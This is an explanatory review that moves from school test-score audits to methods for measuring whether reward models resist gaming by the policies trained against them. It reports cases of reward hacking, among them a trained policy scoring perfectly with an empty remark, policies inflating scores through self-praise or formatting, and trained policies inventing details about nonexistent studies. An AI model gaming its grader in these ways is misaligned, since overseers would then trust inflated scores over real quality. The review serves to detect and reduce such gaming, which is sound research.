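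In grade 4, the difference was statistically significant on all seven forms, with a p-value below 0.001 on six of them. The forms used separate, randomly equivalent groups of students, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In study C, fourth-graders from low-income families also had a larger gap than others, though this effect was only about a third as large as that of being just below passing. Schools with more low-income students also had larger gaps. Results for income and ethnicity were less consistent in the other studies.

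These patterns fit the theory that teachers focused test preparation on the students who mattered most for the school's results. But the researchers compared raw percentages, which can produce different gaps for students of different proficiency even without coaching. Students just below the passing mark differ in proficiency from other students, so this could explain part of the result.

Discarding the noisiest forms may also have favoured the hypothesis. A form's gap scores are more reliable when students really differ in their gaps, so the discarded forms were more likely to be ones where the audit items showed little. The results from those forms reduce this concern somewhat, because on most of them the gap was still significantly larger for students just below passing, for schools with many such students, or for both.

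### Why some audit items found nothing

Many of the seventh-grade audit items were hardly more difficult than the ordinary questions, which suggests that they didn't work as audits. Koretz and colleagues had deliberately changed some questions only slightly, so that any difference in results would come from the broken pattern and not from harder mathematics. They acknowledge that some of the changes may have been too small. They also had no systematic information about how New York's teachers prepared students, so they inferred the likely tricks from past tests. Several eighth-grade items worked so poorly in study A that they replaced them in study B.

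The audit items that tested material outside the state's standards did not produce the strongest results. In grade 4, the forms that used only such items showed the smallest differences between students just below passing and everyone else. Unfamiliar material may be hard for all students, whether or not they were coached for the test.

In study C, the eighth-grade audit failed for a more encouraging reason. The researchers suggest that the state had made the whole test less predictable, which left little difference for the audit to detect. The ordinary questions had become harder that year, and far fewer students scored near the top. Although the eighth-grade audit score was the most reliable in the study, students did almost as well on the audit items as on the ordinary questions, and the two scores were strongly correlated. A small gap can therefore mean that a test resists coaching, but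 it can also mean that the audit items share the test's weaknesses.

### The reliability of a difference

An audit relies on subtracting one score from another, which makes random error a much larger problem. If the two scores have equal variances, then

reliability of the difference = (mean reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

where the mean reliability is the average of the two scores' reliabilities, and the correlation is the one between the scores. With reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.70 and a correlation of 0.75, this gives

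(0.81 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.24

Both scores are fairly consistent on their own, but about three-quarters of the variation in the gap between them is random error. Students who are good at mathematics tend to do well on both sets of questions, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of this shared ability but keeps the random errors from both.

New York's gap scores were also very unreliable. Five of the eight fourth-grade forms reached a reliability of 0.10, but only two forms in the other grades did. The researchers discarded any form below 0.05. Some estimates were negative, which true reliability can't be, so the researchers attribute them to sampling error and count them as zero. Negative estimates are especially likely when the less reliable score also varies more from student to student, as it did here.

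High reliability for the ordinary questions would not rule out inflation, because coaching can raise scores without making them less consistent. If coaching added exactly ten points to every student's score, the reliability would stay the same.

If every student's score were inflated by the same ten points, the reliability of the gap between regular and audit questions would not reveal the inflation. Any variation in the gap could come entirely from random error, so its reliability could be zero. The average gap would still have grown by ten points, which an audit with a common scale could detect. New York's pilots had no common scale, so they relied on differences between groups, which are harder to find in noisy data.

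Noise also makes those differences look smaller. The researchers reported them in standard deviations of the observed gap, which includes random error. If the gap has a reliability of 0.10, a difference of 0.1 observed standard deviations corresponds to 0.1 / √0.10, or about 0.32 standard deviations of the true gap.

Testing more students makes group averages more precise, but it can't make up for having only a few audit items. With four items, one that happens to be unusually hard for an unrelated reason can distort the result however many students answer it. Koretz and colleagues say that the shortage of items caused their most serious problems. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much a longer audit would help:

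new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the original reliability and k is how many times longer the audit becomes. If a four-item audit has a reliability of 0.35, extending it to 20 similar items would raise that to 0.73. This is close to the audit score in the worked example, where the reliability of the gap was still only 0.24. A longer audit would therefore be much better at comparing groups, but could remain too noisy to identify which individual students have inflated scores.

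### Limits on wider use

A test has little room for audit items because students can answer only so many questions. Making the whole test unpredictable would make audit items unnecessary, but Koretz and Béguin consider this impractical. It would require a huge number of new questions, and developers would struggle to compare results across years without some similarity between the tests.

Audits also face a political obstacle because officials, schools and teachers all benefit from rising scores, and an audit can only confirm the reported gains or reduce them. Koretz and Béguin conclude that self-monitoring assessments would require either a change in policy or an organization with no stake in the results.

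The pilots have not led to an established method. *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions*, the Institute of Education Sciences' record of the five-year federal grant of about $1.6 million that supported the work, lists no further trial among the project's publications. Koretz and colleagues recommended basing future audit items on direct evidence of how teachers prepare students, and trying several audit items against the same ordinary question to learn which kinds work.

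## Which existing tests measure a reward model's resistance to gaming?

A reward model resists gaming if true quality keeps rising along with its scores while a policy trains against it. No standard test measures this, but researchers have proposed several tests that approximate it. Those that need the least compute have the reward model score a fixed set of answers written to fool it. Others optimize against the reward model, by selection or by training, and compare its scores with a more trustworthy measure. Developers must choose a reward model before the main training run, so the most useful test takes little compute and predicts how training will turn out.

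### Fixed sets of gamed answers

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 answer pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one that has a deliberate fault. For 784 of the pairs, which concern law, policy and compliance, two New York lawyers wrote or revised the questions and good answers. A language model then rewrote each good answer to add one fault while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The faults include inventing authority, skipping steps in an argument and removing necessary caveats. The other 419 pairs come from the older RewardBench, and their hacked answers are off topic, or polished but wrong.

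The benchmark's score is pairwise accuracy, with ties counting as mistakes. On 967 held-out pairs, eight open reward models averaged between 67.5% and 84.1%. Some did far worse in single categories. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B got every pair right in one reasoning category but only 15 of the 70 pairs in which the hacked answer had lost its caveats. It ranked fourth of the eight by average accuracy and last by accuracy in each model's worst category. The choice of ranking could matter, since Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's score in its weakest category predicted human votes better than its average score did.

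The benchmark's pairs are harder than usual, but it still produces a static agreement score. It covers only anticipated faults, so a reward model could score 95% and still have a serious flaw outside the 13 categories. A low score in one category is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether a policy would ever write answers with that fault during training.

A reward model can improve on a list of faults without improving much elsewhere, as happened with the researchers' own repair method. It estimates how the reward model's internal representation of a hacked answer differs from that of a good one, then makes the final scoring step ignore that difference. The researchers applied it to the three or four professional categories where each reward model was weakest. Their results for the individual models imply that average accuracy rose from 62% to 86% in the targeted categories (their summary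 gives a smaller gain, of 21.1 points) but only from 80% to 81% in the others. Accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate set of fixed pairs, rose by 2.4 points. Neither benchmark involves training a policy, so it is unknown whether the repaired reward models would be better to train against.

### Robustness tests for step graders

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, proposed four criteria for a robust one:

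- Rewording a solution should not change its score.
- Adding a logical error should lower its score.
- No added string of text should raise the score of a flawed solution.
- Training a policy against the grader should raise the policy's true accuracy.

They checked the first two criteria by editing mathematics solutions and measuring how the scores changed. Rewording lowered the average score by no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors had less consistent effects. Changing the numbers in a question but keeping the old solution lowered the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 0.85 on average and the score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B by 0.45. An unjustified assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 and Skywork's by 0.15. The results for solutions paired with the wrong question are harder to interpret, because the paper's text describes Skywork as the stricter grader but its table of averages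 shows a larger drop for Qwen.

For the third criterion, a program with access to the grader's internals searched for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For the fourth, the researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from a difficult American mathematics contest, with the grader's score as the only reward. They did this with the Qwen grader and a smaller version of Skywork.

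| Grader | Average score before and after adding the text | Score during training | True accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.31 and 0.92 | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.29 and 0.25 | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

The search failed completely against the Qwen grader, yet the policy trained against that grader ended up writing a single empty remark, which had no mistakes because it contained no mathematics. Two graders are too few to show how often this happens, but a grader can evidently withstand a direct attack and still fail in training.

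The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the problems were very hard for such a small policy. Without a comparison run that used correct marks, it is unclear how much the policy could have learned from any grader. The graders still clearly failed, because they gave high scores to wrong or empty answers.

Tiwari and colleagues also estimated how much of the score gain came from wording. On a new set of problems, the average Skywork score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after. When the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average dropped to 0.472, so 43% of the gain had depended on wording. The remaining 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems had stayed close to zero. This check can expose a preference for certain wording even if no one knows what the preference is, but it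 requires a trained policy.

### Planted and known flaws

Researchers can measure gaming more precisely if they put the flaw in the reward themselves. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues made the training reward a judge's score plus a bonus for a chosen feature. They date the start of exploitation to the first step when the average gap between the training reward and the judge's score, and the share of high-scoring answers that have the feature, both pass their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. In most runs the pairs gave similar start dates, but in one run the dates were up to 142 steps apart.

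In the six set-ups where the policy discovered the flaw during training, it usually exploited it increasingly within the next 100 steps. The exception was a bonus for a strict format, which the policy adopted slowly. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained policy produced the strict format correctly only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how fast the format spread. How dangerous a flaw is therefore depends partly on how easily the policy can produce what the grader overrates.

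Exploitation also reduced scores on outside tests. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus for self-praise, and 36.1 after training with one. Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark with an LLM judge, might not reveal the damage. A policy that had learned to praise itself while training on instructions scored 10.5 there, slightly more than the original model's 10.3.

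CHERRL can't rank ordinary graders by their resistance to gaming, because it treats the judge's score without the bonus as the truth and so would miss any flaw the judge already had. It is useful for testing detection methods, because the researchers know when exploitation began. They built an LLM agent that searched the training logs for signs of gaming without access to the bonus. The agent detected all six cases, and its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read the logs one step at a time missed three of the six.

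When a flaw is known, researchers can also predict exploitation before the main run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied programming tasks with two known loopholes. Their simulator gives each prompt a probability of producing a correct answer, an answer that uses the loophole, or something else. It learns from small training runs how each batch of answers changes those probabilities, then simulates larger runs to predict the first step at which at least half of the answers use the loophole.

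The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the results of eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median step was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted and real orders of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because the timing varied so much between runs.

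How often the untrained model used a loophole did not determine when exploitation took over. Sampling more answers per prompt made exploitation take over sooner, as did ordering the prompts from easy to hard. When Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose a better order for the same prompts, the policy trained for 96.6% longer before exploitation became dominant. This is good evidence that small runs can predict larger ones. But the simulator compares ways of training against a given grader rather than comparing graders, and it needs a detector for the loophole.

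### Measuring over-optimization by selection

Selection offers a cheaper way to put pressure on a grader, since it needs no training. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used best-of-n sampling to calculate a degree of over-optimization:

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence, and k is the value of x at the largest n. The curve f gives the true quality of the selected answers, and g gives the grader's own score for them. Both curves have the best-of-n form that Gao and colleagues found. If f and g always match, γ is 0.

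Suppose the grader's score rises as g(x) = x while true quality follows f(x) = x − 0.2x². With n up to 1,024, x reaches about 2.44, and γ is 0.48. True quality is still rising there, because it peaks at x = 2.5. A high γ therefore means the grader overstates the improvement, which can happen well before quality declines. The measure also depends on putting both curves on the same scale. Halving all of a grader's scores would change γ, even though the grader would still choose the same answers.

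The researchers calculated γ for 14 open reward models on 500 mathematics problems, using the correctness of the final answer as the measure of true quality. This required scoring more than 500,000 answers per reward model. They then trained two policies with PPO against nine or ten of the reward models. Differences in γ accounted for over 70% of the variation in the trained policies' results (r² > 0.7). Among the measures that involve no training, γ therefore has the most direct evidence that it predicts the results of training, though only in mathematics and for fairly small models.

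Because γ is expensive, Kim and colleagues also looked for an ordinary accuracy test that could stand in for it. They compared 16 designs, four of which show the range of results for one policy:

| Correct answers in the test | Incorrect answers in the test | Variation in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before preference training, as in RewardBench | 3% |
| One answer from GPT-4o in three styles | One answer from GPT-4o in three styles, as in RM-Bench | 41% |
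| One from GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| Three from various models | Three from various models | 94% |

In the RewardBench design, the human solutions were much shorter than the machine-written ones, so a reward model could often distinguish them by length. The best design removed such clues and counted a success only if all three correct answers scored higher than all three incorrect ones. A carefully built agreement test can therefore predict results under selection, although using the same 500 problems for the test and the calculation of γ made prediction somewhat easier here.

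The researchers warn against designing a benchmark purely to predict γ. Designs that explained more than 90% of the variation in γ were not the best predictors of PPO results; one had an r² of only 0.74 with those results, while another design exceeded 0.83. They recommend using γ to check a benchmark rather than as the goal, because it reflects one optimization method and training also depends on the algorithm and its settings. The warning is sensible, but each figure is based on about ten reward models, so the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be chance.

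A newer test looks only at the answers that selection is likely to pick. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from the expected quality of the best of n answers,

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du

where Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at position u in the grader's ranking for a prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. When n = 64, almost half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of the ranking. The test subtracts the average quality of all the answers from the average quality of the top-ranked ones. A negative result means that the grader's favourites are worse than a random choice.

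Gui and colleagues applied the test to 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models. The result was negative in six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all in programming. With one reward model, choosing the program it scored highest out of 32, instead of a random one, lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points.

They ran the test on half of the data to predict where a limit on n would improve results in the other half. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.983 and plain ranking accuracy scored 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. For selection from 32 answers, an agreement score on the right tasks therefore predicted the benefit of a limit about as well as the test did. Only nine of the 130 held-out comparisons showed a clear benefit from a limit, so both scores depend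 on few cases. The test also can't rule out problems beyond 32 answers, since a flaw in the top 0.1% of the ranking would rarely affect a set that small.

### Measuring agreement again after training

After training ends, developers can also have people check the grader on the new answers. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Reasoning* after using reinforcement learning to improve language models' recall of facts. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, supplied the rewards by comparing each short answer with a reference answer and giving it 1 or 0. People then marked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after.

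| Verdicts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and person agreed | 89 | 95 |
| Judge accepted, person rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Judge rejected, person accepted | 11 | 5 |

The researchers argue that gaming would have lowered the agreement, so the improvement in recall was real. They are probably right for short answers that a judge can compare with a reference, but the absence of false acceptances is much better evidence than the rise in agreement. Agreement would also have risen from 89% to 95% if false rejections had fallen from 11 to 0 while five false acceptances appeared, even though the policy had started getting rewarded for wrong answers. The sample is also small. People rejected only 36 of the answers from after training, so the true rate of false acceptances could be up to about 8% even though none were found.

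The drop in false rejections may be an effect of optimization. The researchers suggest that the trained models gave more definite answers, which are easier to judge. A policy can harmlessly raise its reward by stating correct answers in a form that the judge is more likely to accept.

People who read the answers that training produced can notice flaws that nobody had listed. But the result applies only to one policy at one point in training, and it arrives too late to help choose the grader. A cheaper version of this test uses a second grader throughout training. In the rubric dropout experiments, Yang and colleagues used their gold grader every 20 steps to track the share of criteria that only the training grader accepted. Mahmoud and colleagues use a similar measure, the exploitation rate, as well as a self-internalization gap that needs no second grader.

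### How the measures compare

Of these measures, only γ has been compared in published work, across several reward models, with the policies trained against them. Computing γ requires a way to tell which answers are truly good, which is easy to find in mathematics but hard for open-ended writing.

| Measure | Main cost | Does it require training a policy? | Can it find flaws nobody listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
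| RewardHackBench | Scoring about 1,000 pairs | No | No |
| Edited solutions | Writing and checking the edits | No | No |
| Search for text that raises scores | Computing power and access to the grader's internals | No | Yes, but it may miss the ones that training finds |
| Training against a step grader | A training run for each grader, and correct answers | Yes | Yes |
| CHERRL | A training run for each planted flaw | Yes | No |
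| SimHack | About ten small training runs, and a detector for the flaw | Yes, but not the full-size one | No |
| Degree of over-optimization (γ) | Over 500,000 scored answers per reward model, and a measure of true quality | No | Yes, if selection reaches them |
| Quality of top-ranked answers | Many answers per prompt with known quality | No | Yes, up to the number of answers tested |
| Agreement after training | Human marks for each trained policy | Yes | Yes, if they appear in the sample |

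## How would a school-style audit of a reward model work?

In a school-style audit, researchers would train the same policy against each candidate grader, then check how much of the gain in the grader's score also appears on tests that training never rewarded. This is still a proposal. Researchers have tried its parts in separate studies, but none combines them into a procedure for choosing a grader.

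In the comparison with schools, the grader is the test, the policy is the school, and training is test preparation. School researchers take the test as given and ask whether the reported gains are real, but a developer choosing a grader wants to rate the test itself by how much real improvement comes from preparing for it.

Developers also have two advantages over school researchers. They can copy a policy, so every grader can train an identical starting model. They can also save the untrained policy and test it on new questions at any time, which lets them write audit items after seeing what training exploited, without losing the common scale.

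### What the grader overvalues and leaves out

The developer starts by writing down the target of inference without looking at the rubric. For a medical assistant, the target might be advice that a doctor would consider correct, safe and suited to the patient. The developer then compares the qualities in that description with the ones the grader rewards.

Wang and Huang (2026) propose a distortion index for this comparison in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*:

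D = λ × (r / w) + (1 − λ)

Here w is a quality's true importance, r is the grader's weight on it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the grader drives the policy's behaviour. Suppose λ is 0.8. Correct dosing, with a true weight of 0.4 and a grader weight of 0.2, has an index of 0.6. Plain wording, with a true weight of 0.1 and a grader weight of 0.3, has an index of 2.6. Warnings about drug interactions, with a positive true weight but a grader weight of 0, have an index of 0.2. The theory predicts that the policy will neglect the warnings most, relative to their importance.

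The index is better for ranking qualities than for predicting exact effects, because true weights are hard to measure and some qualities take more effort to improve than others. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, estimates a related index from pairs of answers that test particular qualities. Before any training, it flags the qualities to which the reward model responds weakly.

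Editing answers can also show what a grader rewards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how a rubric reward changed. Naming an item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the researchers grouped the same criteria so that none counted unless the whole group was met, naming an item no longer raised the reward. So the way a rubric adds up its criteria can also be exploitable.

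These methods require someone to suspect a feature first. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for unsuspected features by finding pairs of answers that stronger graders rated almost equally but a candidate grader scored very differently. They then had a language model describe the differences. The answers that candidate graders scored higher tended to have more structured formatting, bulleted key points, concluding summaries, disclaimers and lists of outside resources.

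### Content, style and external audits

A content audit scores answers on relevant criteria that the training rubric omits. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a four-billion-parameter model's score on criteria of the kind it had trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1 after rubric training, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same judge applied both sets, so the difference came from the criteria.

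A style audit rewrites answers without changing their substance, then scores them again. Wang, Du and colleagues used eight automatic rewrites, each removing one habit, such as formatting or disclaimers. Together the rewrites accounted for only 6% to 30% of the unsupported gain in the grader's score. A style audit should therefore include general paraphrases as well as rewrites that target known habits, and check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

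An external audit uses a panel of judges from other model families, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, and has people label a sample of the answers. The human labels matter because strong model judges can disagree completely. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric. In medicine, they preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of comparisons. In science, one preferred it in 1% and the other in 90%, so an average of the two would have meant very little. If people compare 200 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, the margin of error on the trained model's win rate is about seven percentage points.

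The audit scores must stay out of the reward. Wang, Du and colleagues also tested audits as a deterrent. During training, they used the stronger graders to check random answers and penalized unsupported scores. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of answers produced a policy that beat the starting model in 71% of comparisons, compared with 67% when they checked 2% or none. Because this made the stronger graders' scores part of the reward, the researchers used separate judges to measure the result.

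### Which criteria make good audit items?

Economists have studied a similar choice with principal–agent models, in which one party sets a measure of success and another decides where to put its effort. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI benchmarks in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*. The best weights for a benchmark's questions, in their model, are

v = (M + aΣ)⁻¹ × M × w

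where w lists the questions' value to society, Σ describes the noise in the results, and a is the developer's aversion to risk. The matrix M describes improvability. Its diagonal entries show how readily each question improves, and its other entries show which questions improve together. With only one question, the formula becomes v = w × M / (M + aΣ), so a question whose noise term equals its improvability gets half the weight that its importance would justify.

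Those weights would be wrong for an audit. They are meant for a score that developers will try to raise, so they are lower for questions where effort may be wasted. An audit should weight each quality by its importance alone, or it will understate the neglect of qualities that are hard to improve.

The matrix is more useful for choosing audit items, because the model predicts that working towards weights v improves the questions by M × v. Suppose a grader rewards only correct dosing, and the entry that links dosing to drug warnings is 0.2. Training that raises dosing by 1 point would raise warnings by 0.2 points. If the entry were 0.9, warnings would improve almost as much as dosing without being rewarded, so auditing them would add little information. A good audit item matters to the target, has little noise and can improve with training, but doesn't improve along with the criteria already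 in the rubric.

Haupt and colleagues estimated how much it would cost to improve performance on thousands of benchmark questions. Training on example answers was the cheapest method for 50% of the questions, reinforcement learning for 35%, and more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) for 14%. A question that responds only to pretraining would show almost no gain under any grader, so it couldn't help a developer choose between graders. The study measured how improvable each question was separately and didn't estimate which questions improve together, so a developer would have to learn that from trial training runs.

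### Training the same policy against each grader

The developer first has the untrained policy answer new prompts, then scores the answers with every candidate grader and every audit. The developer then trains a fresh copy of the policy against each grader, using the same prompts, algorithm and settings, and saves copies at several levels of optimization pressure, for example after choosing the best of 4, 16 and 64 answers and after 50, 200 and 600 steps of reinforcement learning. Repeating each run with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

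Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, but optimized an AI agent's written instructions rather than training its network. They kept the agent, the optimizer and the budget the same and changed only the grader, testing four versions with two runs each. They then scored all the results with one standard grader on 120 tasks about new topics. Performance on these tasks got worse when the grader gave the optimizer a single total instead of feedback on each quality.

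Lumer and colleagues' main experiment also shows why both gains should be measured on the same new prompts. The agent's score rose by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose the best instructions, but by only 0.079 on 500 new tasks. Treating the second gain as an audit of the first would suggest that 61% of the improvement was false, even though the same grader scored both sets. They attribute the difference mainly to choosing the luckiest candidate on a small, noisy sample, not to gaming.

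### Inflation and transfer share

Two numbers summarize the comparison:

inflation = grader gain − audit gain

transfer share = audit gain / grader gain

A transfer share of 1 means the audit score rose as much as the grader's score, and a share of 0 means the audit score didn't rise. The share is negative if the audit score fell while the grader's score rose.

Both numbers use gains instead of final scores because a grader may score too high from the start. In the CHERRL study, Wang and colleagues describe a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and define gaming as growth in the bias during training. If a grader gives every answer ten points too many both before and after training, subtracting one score from the other cancels the excess.

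Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that subtracting true quality from a grader's score gives a gap that depends on the scale of each, and recommends reporting both scores separately. Transfer share, like γ, depends on units, so doubling all of a grader's scores would halve it.

If the grader and the audit panel apply the same rubric to the same answers, their points are already comparable. Otherwise, the developer can divide each one's gain by the standard deviation of its scores on a fixed set of answers generated before training. Wang, Du and colleagues did this with answers from three starting models. As with correlations, it is better to use the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt. On Landesberg's chatbot data, switching from the overall standard deviation to the within-prompt one would multiply the transfer share by 1.17.

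Random error in the audit widens the spread of its scores, which makes gains look smaller when measured in standard deviations. If the audit has a reliability of 0.64, a true gain of 0.20 standard deviations appears as 0.16. Using the same audit for every candidate lowers all of their shares by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change.

### Two invented graders

Suppose a developer has three candidate graders, A, B and C. The developer measures the gains for A and B in standard deviations after the same amount of training. Grader C barely distinguishes between the policy's answers.

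| Grader | Pairwise agreement | Gain on the grader | Gain on the audit | Inflation | Transfer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| B | 88% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| C | 85% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

B produced more real improvement than A, and its score was a better guide to how much the policy had improved. But a developer who looked at agreement, or at the rise in the grader's own score, would choose A.

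Ordinary noise can't explain A's result. If score and quality are jointly normal, the transfer share equals their correlation, which is sin(π × (agreement − 0.5)). The expected share is then 0.97 for A and 0.93 for B. If A's errors had been normally distributed noise, its gain of 0.30 would have produced a gain of 0.29 on the audit.

The audit gain has to appear beside the share, as grader C shows. All of C's tiny gain is real, but the policy has learned almost nothing. C's share is also unreliable, because an error of 0.01 in either gain would change it by a third or more. Wang, Du and colleagues calculate their version of the share only when the grader's gain is at least 0.25. Under that rule, they would calculate B's share only after more training.

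A grader with a low share can also produce a large improvement. If training against another grader raised the score it gave by 0.80, and its share was 0.40, the audit gain would be 0.32, nearly twice B's. The developer might reasonably prefer that grader, but would need the audit to decide when to stop training.

### Transfer shares in a real experiment

Wang, Du and colleagues borrow the economic idea of rent, meaning income that doesn't reflect any value produced, and report a "capture index" equal to 1 minus the transfer share. They trained two small policies, one from the Qwen model family and one from Llama, against two graders built from the same families. Both graders had a pairwise accuracy of 79.8%. Two larger reward models supplied the audit score. Converted to transfer shares, the results are:

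| Policy | Grader | Best-of-n, KL of 4 | Reinforcement learning, KL of 4 | End of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.72 | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.34 |

The audit's result depends on the amount of optimization pressure. At a KL divergence of 4, the Llama grader had the higher transfer share for both policies under reinforcement learning, but best-of-n selection showed little difference between the graders. By the end of training, the two graders' transfer shares were close again. An audit at only one of these points could have given a misleading ranking.

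The choice of policy affected the final shares more than the choice of grader did. Wang, Du and colleagues suggest that the Llama policy started out weaker and had less real quality to gain. It also drifted further from its starting point, so the two policies' final shares weren't measured at equal optimization pressure. A developer should audit graders with the policy they plan to train, or one very like it.

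In this experiment, equal agreement led to similar final shares for each policy, but the shares don't show that training with the two graders produced different faults. When asked about studies, laws and companies that don't exist, policies trained with the Qwen grader invented details at least 97% of the time. Policies trained with the Llama grader did so 17% to 30% of the time, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% for the Qwen-trained policies. An audit should report gains and losses for each important quality as well as an overall share.

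The same study suggests that graders trained on more comparisons transfer more. When the policies chose the best of 64 answers, the average share that transferred was 0.58 for graders trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.75 for 20,000 and 0.83 for 80,000.

The 12 reinforcement learning runs behind the table took 362 hours of processor time on A100 chips, or about 30 hours each, which is modest by the standards of AI research. The models had only one to two billion parameters, so an audit with a large policy would take far more computing time.

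### Rubric dropout, the nearest existing practice

Yang and colleagues' rubric dropout experiments come close to a continuous audit. Every 20 steps, both the training grader and a stronger judge from another model family scored the policy's answers to prompts outside the training data. The test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics, so this was a content audit as well as an external one. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training grader, so it was affordable for periodic checks but not for scoring every training answer.

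In medicine, the gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points for the eight-billion-parameter model. Both judges used the same rubrics, so the growth of up to 15 points is inflation as defined above. If the training grader's bias is b and the stronger judge's is c, then

inflation = change in b − change in c

A constant bias in either judge cancels out, but a bias that varies with quality can widen the gap even without gaming. This would happen if the stronger judge gave only half credit for every real improvement. The stronger judge's score would still rise, though, so the fall that Yang and colleagues observed is better evidence of gaming than the widening gap.

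Yang and colleagues decline to interpret the size of the gap, because the stronger judge is not ground truth. Using a transfer share goes further than they do, since it relies on the size of the change. Their study also compared ways of training against a single grader, whereas an audit would keep the training method fixed and change the grader.

Their remedy is to leave out random criteria at each training step, which resembles making a school test less predictable. At least three criteria always remain, and the grader scores all answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so the answers can be compared fairly.

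Suppose one answer's advantage comes from a single criterion and another's comes from 25 equally weighted criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, the noise in the first answer's advantage is as large as its average advantage, while the noise in the second's is only a fifth of its average. Random omission therefore makes the reward for a single trick less consistent than the reward for broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than an established explanation of their results.

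The table gives the stronger judge's average score, as a percentage, between steps 400 and 600.

| Parameters | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, 30% dropped | Medicine, 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

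The improvement in science is fairly convincing, because all six dropout runs beat the full rubric by 2 to 7 points. The evidence in medicine is weaker. The largest gain there was 3 points, for the four-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped, but when Yang and colleagues repeated that run, it scored 23.1, no better than with the full rubric. They ran almost every other set-up only once, so chance could explain most of the medical differences.

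Dropping too many criteria also hurt performance. With 60% of the medical criteria removed, the largest model scored 27.7, slightly below its score with the full rubric, possibly because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Keeping all the criteria but giving more weight to those on which answers differed most lowered the score to 27.0. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to game, although they tested a simplified version of the method.

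Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens random dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, and report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain again depends on which medical run they used for comparison. The better of the two ordinary dropout runs scored 26.2, higher than both runs that dropped similar criteria together (25.9 and 25.1).

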